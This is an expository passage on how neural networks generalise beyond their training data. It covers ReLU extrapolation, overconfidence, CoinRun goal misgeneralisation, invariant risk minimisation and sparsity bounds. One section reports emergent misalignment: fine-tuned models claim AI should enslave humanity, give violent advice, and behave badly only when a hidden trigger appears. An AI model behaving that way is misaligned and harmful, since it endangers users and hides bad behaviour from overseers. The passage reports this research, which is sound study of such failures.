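If the true function is linear, a ReLU network can learn it correctly everywhere, but only if the training data surround the origin. Xu and colleagues proved that the network then converges to the correct function as the number of examples grows. When they restricted some inputs to values of one sign, or held one input constant, the errors outside the data became much larger. Linear regression would recover the function from positive values alone, because it can represent only linear functions. A ReLU network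 can have one slope for positive values and another for negative ones, so it needs data on both sides. A pixel that is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog is an input held constant, and Xu and colleagues suggest that missing combinations of inputs like this are one reason spurious features do harm.

Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. Networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions well. A two-layer network of units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic, but a four-layer one did not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes. The developer's choice of units and number of layers therefore shapes what the model does beyond its data, even if the developer does not intend it to.

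### Growing confidence and constant answers

A classifier gives each of its $K$ classes a score $f_k(x)$ and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

In a ReLU network, class scores change linearly far from the data, so the gaps between them widen in proportion to distance. If the score for pneumonia exceeds the score for healthy by $2t$ at distance $t$, the model's probability of pneumonia is 0.88 at $t=1$, 0.98 at $t=2$ and 0.99995 at $t=5$. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in almost every direction the confidence in some class approaches 100%, whether or not that class is correct. The proof requires only that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in any of the network's linear regions, a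 condition Hein et al. consider very weak.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested image classifiers, multiplying random noise by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixels outside the permitted range, but when the researchers brought the pixels back into range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of these images.

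Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 74% on photographs of classrooms. House numbers and classrooms belong to none of the ten categories, so the network should have given each category 10%, and its confidence on them was still much too high.

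Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this fall reflects a general pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, the outputs of deep networks tend to drift towards one constant answer, which is often close to the best answer a model could give without looking at the input at all:

$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f,y_i).$$

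With squared error, $f^*$ is the average training answer. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the share of each class in the training data. If 30% of the hospital's training images show pneumonia, the network's output for very unfamiliar images would move towards a 30% probability of pneumonia.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to separate, the closer the main network's outputs came to $f^*$. Networks that predicted a mean and a variance predicted a larger variance as the shift grew, in line with $f^*$. This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar inputs simply make all outputs smaller, which would also lower a classifier's confidence.

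The mechanism seems to lie in the later layers. Training aligns each layer's weights with the patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces patterns that match the weights less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the network's constants dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in one of the final layers to zero, the remaining constants gave an output close to $f^*$. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and do not claim to know in general when outputs will drift towards $f^*$ or how far.

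Growing confidence and drift towards a constant concern different ways of leaving the data. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to a single input scaled up without limit, while Kang and colleagues' theory covers inputs of limited size with unfamiliar patterns. The simplified network in Kang and colleagues' theory has no constants in its hidden layers, so doubling the input doubles the output. An unfamiliar pattern of ordinary size produces a weak signal, which can become strong if the pattern is multiplied by a million. X-rays from another scanner are closer to the case Kang and colleagues describe, whereas a measurement that is a thousand times too large because it was recorded in the wrong unit is closer to the case in the theorem.

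For images, the confidence figures of Hein and colleagues suggest that predictions drift towards the constant but stop well short of it. Even if they reached it, the constant would be a cautious diagnosis rather than a correct one. Changing a network's design can also change its predictions far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that networks whose units respond only near stored training points assign almost equal probability to every class when the input is far from those points. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a ReLU classifier an extra class whose score outgrows all the others far from the data.

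### An agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Outside the training distribution, the agent can fail by acting incompetently or by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call it goal misgeneralisation, a term Rohin Shah had proposed.

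Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, sees only the screen's pixels, and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Go to the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward in training, just as the two rules for the cat and dog photographs had the same loss.

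Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Training in CoinRun consistently produced this wrong rule across different random seeds, whereas the underspecified networks of D'Amour and colleagues behaved differently from one another despite identical training recipes.

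The agent's success rate on the moved coins is hard to interpret, because a moved coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end, where the agent can collect it without seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. Its agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and it may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

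The agent could have learned either to go right or to head for the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The training method also produces a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's learning. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to those values. The two components had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although they were trained together on the same levels.

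When only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In a similar game, a mouse was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was instead spread over a region near the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising because going to the corner no longer earned the full reward.

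In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line could go to either a red diagonal line or a yellow gem at test time. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure if the designer wanted the agent to follow shape rather than colour, but the training reward was consistent with both.

### Language models and ambiguous instructions

A language model already has behaviours for many situations when fine-tuning begins, and further training on ambiguous data may leave them alone or overwrite them. One series of experiments, mostly on the Qwen-235B-A22B model, used prompts with a tag that named the language of the answer. In the fine-tuning data, the tag always said English and another model had written the answers in English, so the data fit both "follow the tag" and "always answer in English". Before fine-tuning, the model already answered such prompts in English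 at least 95% of the time, so there was almost nothing to correct.

Before fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish when the tag said Spanish. Afterwards it answered in English, although it kept more than 90% of its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the experimenters swapped the two languages, so that every training tag said Spanish, the model still followed English tags. It also followed a Spanish tag after training on a mixture of English, French and German tags, but after training on a mixture of "English", "British English" and "Scottish English" tags, it answered Spanish tags in English.

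Linear regression offers a partial explanation. Suppose a model predicts $y=wz+b$, where $z$ stands for the tag, and starts with $w=3$ and $b=0$. If $z$ is 1 and the answer is 3 in every training example, any $w$ and $b$ with $w+b=3$ fit the data. Many training methods add a small penalty on large weights, here $w^2+b^2$, which among these solutions is smallest at $w=b=1.5$. The fit in training remains nearly perfect, but the prediction at $z=0$ moves from 0 to 1.5 because the model has become less sensitive to $z$, which never varied in training. This does not explain why unused abilities such as recalling facts survived much better than the habit of reading the tag.

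Small changes in wording affected the language model's output in ways that the regression model cannot explain. After training on requests to mention plants, the language model mentioned plants even when a prompt asked for animals, but training on requests to mention elephants did not make it mention elephants when a prompt asked for cats.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behaviour much further from the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the broader effects in the original experiments were most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

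According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the research, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers claimed that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice. Because the questions were selected, the 20% is not an estimate for everyday conversation.

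The control experiments kept the task almost the same. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. *Emergent Misalignment*, the earlier account of this work, reports that insecure code did not produce it either when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class. Vulnerable code therefore cannot be the whole cause. Plausibly, code that harms an unsuspecting user fits both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", while code for a class fits the second rule poorly. In another experiment, the models learned to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a certain trigger, and their answers to other questions were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

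### A shortcut that a larger vocabulary removed

In CoinRun and the language-tag experiments, training favoured a shortcut over the rule the designers intended. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found conditions under which training favours the rule instead, even though the shortcut worked on every training example.

Their task is to continue an abstract pattern. The model reads five arbitrary words. The first three give an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the next two begin a new example that the model has to complete. After "lamp river river stone cloud" the correct answer is "cloud", because the first three words follow ABB. After "lamp river lamp stone cloud" it is "stone". A model that has learned the general rule copies the fourth word if the third matches the first, and the fifth if the third matches the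 second.

Li and Webb created a shortcut by restricting the roles of words in training. In the extreme case, half the vocabulary appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A model can then succeed by memorising which words belong to which half, because the third word alone reveals the pattern. At test time, Li and Webb swapped the roles of the two halves. In the illustration below, "lamp" and "stone" are A-words in training, and "river" and "cloud" are B-words. The shortcut is to copy the fourth word if the third is an A-word, and the fifth if the third is a B-word.

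| Prompt | Pattern | Possible in training? | General rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp river lamp stone cloud | ABA | Yes | stone | stone |
| lamp river river stone cloud | ABB | Yes | cloud | cloud |
| river lamp river cloud stone | ABA | No | cloud | stone |
| river lamp lamp cloud stone | ABB | No | stone | cloud |

The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch, using the same design as GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. In the restricted-role experiments, each model trained on five million distinct prompts. Every model was nearly perfect on new prompts that kept the training roles. When the roles were exchanged, models trained with fully restricted roles and a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with a larger vocabulary succeeded, even though the shortcut was just as reliable in their training data.

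This may be because this kind of shortcut requires more memorisation as the vocabulary grows. A model has to memorise 100 roles for 100 words and 10,000 roles for 10,000 words, while comparing the third word with the first two takes the same procedure for any number of words. Li and Webb had expected more diverse data to make shortcuts less viable, and the results support this.

Li and Webb also tested whether the networks represent the pattern separately from the words. They averaged a network's internal activity at the third word over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, then subtracted one average and added the other while the network processed a new prompt. If the network represents the pattern separately, its answer should switch to the one that the opposite pattern requires. For models trained without restricted roles, the share of answers that switched was close to zero with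 a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% with 100, and nearly 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words and ten patterns instead of two, it was 95%. These figures were measured when a model first became accurate. When Li and Webb trained the models with small vocabularies long past that point, the share eventually rose sharply.

Architecture made little difference. A network without attention, the operation that lets a transformer compare words at different positions, failed and succeeded on exchanged roles under much the same conditions as the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that the outcome depends mainly on the diversity of the data, not on architecture. But network size mattered in their results. With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer transformer had a switching share of 0% when it first became accurate, compared with 96% for a two-layer transformer. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked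 the capacity for the statistical solution.

On a different task, a large vocabulary of about 20,000 words did not give full protection. The model read two names, each followed by an attribute, and had to recall the attribute of one of them. When every word could appear only as a name or only as an attribute, the corresponding switching share fell from 100% to 44%. This share measures the internal mechanism, not accuracy on exchanged roles, so the model may have had another way to answer correctly.

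The pattern experiment shows that networks don't always take an available shortcut. This is compatible with the two-worlds argument, because the models with large vocabularies succeeded only to the extent that their preference matched what Li and Webb chose to count as correct.

### Can the preference be predicted?

A developer can partly predict, before training, what a simple network will do where it has no data. The type of unit indicates the shape of the network's function beyond the data, and the developer can calculate the constant output that Kang and colleagues describe from the training labels. But the developer can't tell from these how close a given network will come to that constant on a given new input.

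Predictions about agents are more qualitative. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal if the substitute is simpler for the network to detect or brings more frequent feedback than the intended goal. In one of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key. This fits the expectation about frequent feedback, but a designer could not have used that expectation to predict whether an agent would prefer yellow objects or diagonal lines.

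"Simpler" is also hard to define before training, as Goodman's argument about vocabulary would suggest. Experimenters have trained small networks on the entries that two mathematical operations share, then checked which operation the networks applied to the remaining entries. They could not find a measure of complexity under which the networks always applied the simpler operation.

Fine-tuning language models has repeatedly produced results that researchers did not foresee. Betley and colleagues describe broad misalignment as unexpected, and *weird generalization and inductive backdoors* treats it as one example of models' wider tendency to extend narrow new behaviours in ways that are hard to predict from the training set. Knowing that fine-tuning on plants transferred to animals would not have helped anyone predict that fine-tuning on elephants would not transfer to cats.

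Developers could instead run a trial on a small model and test it on the unfamiliar inputs, but this could make the training data look safer than they would be for a large model. Li and Webb found that the small transformer adopted the general mechanism straight away, while the large one first relied on a shortcut. In the experiments with language tags and similar instructions, smaller Qwen models were less likely than larger ones to lose their original behaviour.

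## Which added assumptions make generalisation beyond the data possible?

How the networks in these experiments generalised depended on biases that nobody had stated in advance. Theorists instead state an assumption about the task and prove what follows from it. Arjovsky requires such an assumption to hold at least approximately in real problems and to be strong enough that a suitable method generalises better. The assumptions below limit how many features matter, what can change between environments, or what form the rule can take.

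### Few relevant features

Aaronson and colleagues assume that the correct answer depends on only a few features. They divide each input into $n$ features, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and suppose that the correct rule $f$ uses at most $k$ of them. The learner considers only rules that also use at most $k$ features, and picks one, $h$, that fits all $m$ training examples. Let $A$ be the set of features that $f$ or $h$ uses. For some constant $C$, a sample of

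$$m \ge C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

examples is enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such $h$ has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution that gives the features in $A$ the same joint distribution as in training.

The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the rules are once the learner has chosen $k$ features. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules such as "pneumonia if the reading exceeds 5", $d$ is 1, because no threshold can label the lower of two readings pneumonia and the higher one healthy. The term $k\log n$ accounts for the learner not knowing which features matter, and it grows slowly with $n$. With $k=3$, it is about 21 for a thousand features and 41 for a million.

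The proof is short. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree about an input depends only on the features in $A$. If these have the same joint distribution in training and in use, the two rules disagree equally often in both:

$$P_{\text{use}}(h\ne f)=P_{\text{train}}(h\ne f)\le\varepsilon.$$

The inequality is the usual guarantee for new data from the training distribution. All other features can change in any way, including to values that never occurred in training, so the theorem covers some support shifts. An approximate match on $A$ is also enough, but requires more examples.

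In the "grue" puzzle, let the features be the time $t$ and a number $e$, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule outputs 1 for green and 0 for blue. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" is $f=e$, which uses one feature, while the grue version also needs the time, so $k=1$ excludes it. Since $t$ is then not in $A$, it doesn't matter that the rule is used only at dates later than those in training.

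Goodman's imaginary speakers could make the same argument for grue. They would use a feature $e'$ that equals $e$ before 2030 and $1-e$ afterwards, so that the rule for grue needs one feature and the rule for green needs two. The theorem therefore depends on the choice of features. Aaronson and colleagues accept this, and their account includes the claim that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels.

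It might seem enough for the features of the true rule alone to keep their distribution. But suppose that $f(x)=x_1$ and that $x_2=0$ in every training example. The rule

$$h(x)=x_1\oplus x_2,$$

where $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, then fits the training data perfectly. If $x_2=1$ throughout use, $h$ is wrong every time, although $x_1$ has the same distribution as before. The theorem gives no guarantee here because $h$ uses $x_2$, whose distribution has changed. Setting $k=1$ would have excluded $h$, but $k=2$ allows it. The rule that swaps cats and dogs when a pixel is yellow has the same structure. A rule for recognising animals needs many pixels, so a developer who sets $k$ just one too high may let a swapping rule back in.

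Assuming sparsity also doesn't help to separate two features that always agree in training. In CoinRun, for example, "go to the coin" and "go right" each need roughly one feature, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either. Moving the coin changes the joint distribution of the two features, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Real data are often too noisy for any sparse rule to fit perfectly. Under the same matching condition, the bound on the error rate becomes $\text{opt}+\lambda+\varepsilon$, where opt is the lowest training error rate of any candidate rule and $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training error and error in use that any single rule achieves. For example, if opt is 4% and the rule with the lowest sum errs on 5% of inputs in training and 5% in use, the bound is 14% plus $\varepsilon$. Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ from the training data, because it includes errors in use.

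A network's first layer usually mixes its inputs, so a rule that depends on three input features can depend on every feature after mixing. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version of their guarantee for rules of the form $f(x)=g(Wx)$, where the matrix $W$ reduces the input to $k$ weighted sums. This version holds if the sums that $f$ and $h$ use keep their joint distribution. But the required number of examples can grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$, and $g$ must come from a suitably limited class.

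They also tried sparsity on American census data from 2024. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the records of 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on 58,797 Texans. They varied a penalty on the weights to control how many of the 711 available columns the model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, in per cent.

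| Columns used (average) | California, held-out data | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2 | 83.3 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 449 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

The models with 102 and 702 columns were almost equally accurate in California, but their accuracy differed by more than nine points in Texas. A developer with only Californian data could not have known that 102 columns would do best in Texas. Choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy would have meant using 449 columns, which was about half a point less accurate in Texas than using 102. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association between sparsity and accuracy in the new state. They measured how much each column's distribution changed, but the theorem concerns the joint distribution, including features of a true rule that nobody knows.

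Training data can refute the assumption that only a few features are relevant, if no sparse rule fits the data, but they cannot confirm it. Unlabelled data from the new setting would show whether the features in $h$ have changed, but not whether $f$ also depends on other features.

### More than one environment

In Arjovsky's model of disease severity, sparsity would favour the wrong feature. At the hospital with $\beta=10$, a learner limited to one feature would choose $X_2$, which predicts severity far better there than $X_1$. Arjovsky adds a second hospital, with $\beta=20$, and fits a separate regression at each. A regression on both features gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\beta^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\beta/(\beta^2+1)$.

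| Features in the regression | Weights at $\beta=10$ | Weights at $\beta=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.0995 | 0.0499 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.0099 and 0.0990 | 0.0025 and 0.0499 |

Only the weight on $X_1$ alone stays the same, so a developer who assumes that a reliable relation is the same at every hospital can discard $X_2$.

The weights in the last row would have stayed the same if $X_2$ were a cause of severity, so their change also counts against that rival explanation. This inference assumes that the process that sets $Y$, given its causes, is the same at both hospitals, which the records alone cannot show.

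Pooling the two hospitals' records has a different effect from comparing them. With equal numbers of patients from each, ERM gives the predictor $0.185X_1+0.054X_2$. Its average error over the two hospitals is 0.18, but its error at $\beta=-200$ is about 277. Minimising the larger of the two hospitals' errors doesn't solve the problem either. Arjovsky shows that, under mild conditions, this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors, and here the predictor that minimises any such average gives $X_2$ a positive weight.

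Jonas Peters and colleagues developed invariant causal prediction, a method that compares environments to find subsets of features whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. Thirty features already have more than a billion subsets. The method has a more basic problem with images, because a shadow on the lung can appear in different places, so no fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the diagnosis.

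Arjovsky and his co-authors designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such inputs. It learns a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into new features, and a predictor $w$ that uses them. The same $w$ has to be the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}.$$

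The weight $w=1$ is best at both hospitals if $\Phi$ keeps only $X_1$, but no single pair of weights is best at both if $\Phi$ keeps both features. A representation that discards both features also satisfies the constraint, but it has higher error than one that keeps only $X_1$.

Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty. It multiplies all the predictions by a number $w$ and penalises a model if changing $w$ slightly from 1 would reduce the error in some environment:

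$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Predicting by $X_1$ incurs no penalty, but the pooled predictor does, because its predictions are too small at the first hospital and too large at the second. Multiplying its predictions by 1.53 would be best at the first hospital, and by 0.84 at the second.

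However, two hospitals are not enough to single out $X_1$. The predictor $-0.796X_1+0.060X_2$ also incurs no penalty, and its errors at the two hospitals, 1.60 and 0.40, add up to 2, the same total as for $X_1$. The objective therefore scores the two predictors equally, although the second has an error of about 358 at $\beta=-200$. Adding a third hospital with $\beta=30$ would distinguish them.

Arjovsky's general guarantee for linear representations requires more than

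$$d_x-r+\frac{d_x}{r}$$

sufficiently different environments, where $d_x$ is the number of observed features and $r$ is the number of independent features in the representation. With 784 pixels and $r=1$, that is more than 1,567 hospitals. Arjovsky calls the result pessimistic and proves that two environments are almost always enough in a narrower family of problems, in which the answer is yes or no and has a hidden cause and a hidden effect.

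The guarantee also requires the stable relation to hold in all environments, including those the developer has not seen. Data from several hospitals can refute this for a given feature, as they did for $X_2$, but a relation that holds across the training hospitals may still fail at the next one. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls the practical problem "doubly underspecified", because developers observe only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each.

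### Criticism of invariant prediction

Comparing environments is informative only if the right things differ between them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a related requirement, that a predictor have the same error in every training environment. In its version of the example, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, but the amounts of noise vary instead of $\beta$. The method selects the cause, $X_1$, if only the noise in $X_2$ varies, and the consequence, $X_2$, if only the noise in $Y$ varies. If both vary, no predictor meets the requirement. The developer would therefore need to know what differs between the hospitals to tell whether the method has selected the cause or the consequence.

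IRM also has weaknesses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and may then generalise worse than ERM. Rosenfeld and colleagues found in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that with nonlinear representations IRM can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, even though IRM is meant for cases where they differ.

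A further problem in classification is that a rule can depend on a spurious feature and still make no errors in any training environment. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a stable feature $x_s$ that is 0 or 1 and always equals the correct answer. A spurious feature $x_u$, also 0 or 1, usually agrees with it, but how often depends on the environment. The rule "answer 1 if $2x_s+x_u>1.5$" is right for all four combinations, so adding environments of this kind will not reveal that it depends on $x_u$. If $x_u$ later takes the value 3, the rule answers 1 even when $x_s$ is 0.

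Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee success if the stable features take values in use that they never took in training. Linear regression doesn't require this overlap, because numerical answers fix the slope of a line, whereas yes-or-no answers can leave many possible boundaries between the two classes. When the features do overlap, Ahuja and colleagues propose also limiting how much information the representation carries, which favours dropping $x_u$. This limit is similar to sparsity, so the premise of stable relations has to be combined with a premise about simplicity.

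ERM has been hard to beat in experiments on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for learning from several environments under equal conditions on DomainBed, a collection of tests, and found that carefully tuned ERM did about as well as the specialised methods. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods also do about as well as ERM on WILDS, a second collection, and claims that its own method improves on ERM on almost all datasets.

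Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested the causal idea on tabular data, where features have clear meanings. They took 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several domains, and selected the features that influence the answer. In every task, models using all available features were more accurate than those using only the causal ones, both in the training domain and in new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to a new domain. Specialised causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

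The severity example suggests how this can happen. The pooled predictor has a smaller error than $X_1$ alone at every hospital with $\beta$ between about 3.8 and 29.6, a much wider range than the training values of 10 and 20. Discarding $X_2$ reduces the error only at hospitals outside that range. If real domains differ moderately, a model with all the features can have the smaller error in every comparison and still be the riskier choice under an extreme change.

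*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) offers two other explanations. Some non-causal features were also stable across the domains, so leaving them out discarded reliable information. For several of the causal features, the relation to the answer changed, which is a rule shift. The paper argues that the results therefore show that the assumptions behind causal generalisation did not hold, and do not test whether causal predictors generalise better when they do. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is of little practical help to developers, who cannot tell from a list of causes which relations will stay the same.

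### A restricted form of rule

Christiansen and colleagues assume a class of functions narrow enough that any two functions in it that agree on the training support must agree everywhere. If the training distribution also determines $f$ on its support, a model can generalise to inputs outside the support, however far away they are, for the same kinds of intervention as in their impossibility theorem.

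Straight lines satisfy the condition, and so do some weighted sums of known functions,

$$f(x)=\gamma_0\nu_0(x)+\gamma_1\nu_1(x)+\dots+\gamma_p\nu_p(x).$$

The functions $\nu_j$ must be linearly independent on the support, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero at every training input only if all the weights are zero.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay. Let $x_1=1$ if the patient has diabetes and $x_2=1$ if the patient has heart disease. The records include patients with neither condition, who stay 4 days on average, patients with diabetes alone, who stay 7, and patients with heart disease alone, who stay 6. They include no patient with both. Three forms of rule fit these averages perfectly:

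| Form of rule | Neither | Diabetes | Heart disease | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: $4+3x_1+2x_2$ | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Multiplicative: $4\times1.75^{x_1}\times1.5^{x_2}$ | 4 | 7 | 6 | 10.5 |
| With interaction: $4+3x_1+2x_2+\gamma x_1x_2$ | 4 | 7 | 6 | $9+\gamma$ |

If the hospital knows that the effects add, it can work out from the records that patients in the fourth case stay 9 days on average. If it knows that the effects multiply, the answer is 10.5 days. The third form fails the condition because $x_1x_2$ is zero for every patient in the records, so any value of $\gamma$ fits them equally well. If the two medical conditions aggravate each other and patients with both stay 20 days on average, the additive rule is wrong by 11 days, although it fits every recorded average exactly.

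Compositional rules, which apply one function to the output of another, can also carry over to new combinations. For example, suppose that each scanner converts tissue density into brightness by its own linear function, and that the diagnosis depends only on density. A hospital can learn the diagnostic rule from one scanner's images and the second scanner's function from a few calibration objects. It can then diagnose pneumonia from the second scanner's images, even if that scanner has never recorded a case. This fails if the second scanner blurs the edges of a shadow and the diagnosis depends on them, because the assumed linear function can't represent blur.

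A weaker assumption limits how steep the function can be. If no candidate has a slope greater than $K$, two candidates that agree on the support can differ by at most $2K\Delta$ at a distance $\Delta$ from it. Christiansen and colleagues show that if all the interventions cut the link between $X$ and the hidden variables, any candidate that matches $f$ on the support has a worst-case squared error within $4K^2\Delta^2$ of the best achievable, where $\Delta$ is now the greatest distance from the support that the interventions reach. If blood pressure changes by at most 2 mmHg per unit of drug concentration, two candidates that agree on the support can differ by at most 4 mmHg one unit beyond it. Ten units beyond it, they can differ by 40 mmHg, so the assumption is useful mainly near the data.

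Training data can refute an assumed form in the region they cover. If the hospital's records included patients with both conditions who stayed 20 days, they would rule out the additive rule. But even in that region, the data may barely distinguish two forms that diverge widely outside it. Between $x=2.9$ and $x=3$, the curve $y=x^2$ and its tangent at 3 differ by at most 0.01, which a little measurement noise would hide. Evidence for a form beyond the data has to come from knowledge of the mechanism or from examples in the new region. In the hospital case, a few patients with both conditions would be enough to reveal an error of 11 days.

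## Does larger and more varied training data remove the limit?

A few patients with both diabetes and heart disease would have shown the hospital that its additive rule was wrong. Developers of large models also add more varied data, but on a huge scale, collecting text, images and code from as many sources as they can. Their models now handle many tasks that earlier models could not. This may be because large models have become better at generalising beyond their training data. Alternatively, they may generalise about as well as before, but their training data now cover so much that few tests fall far outside.

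High scores fit both readings. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how far each test input is from the training data and whether success declines with distance. They can't measure this for a commercial model whose training data are secret, but they can train small models on data they built, or test large models on tasks that are too rare or too new to be common in the training data. A stricter test would be to remove everything that resembles the test inputs from the training set and retrain the model, which is expensive for a large model.

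### More data from the same distribution

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested each on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one. They converted each accuracy $a$ to $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as large as one from 50% to 51%.

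On this scale, the models often lay very close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
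| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training set. More data moved a model up along the line but did not change the line. Suppose, for illustration, that the line is

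$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{shifted}})=\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}})-0.5.$$

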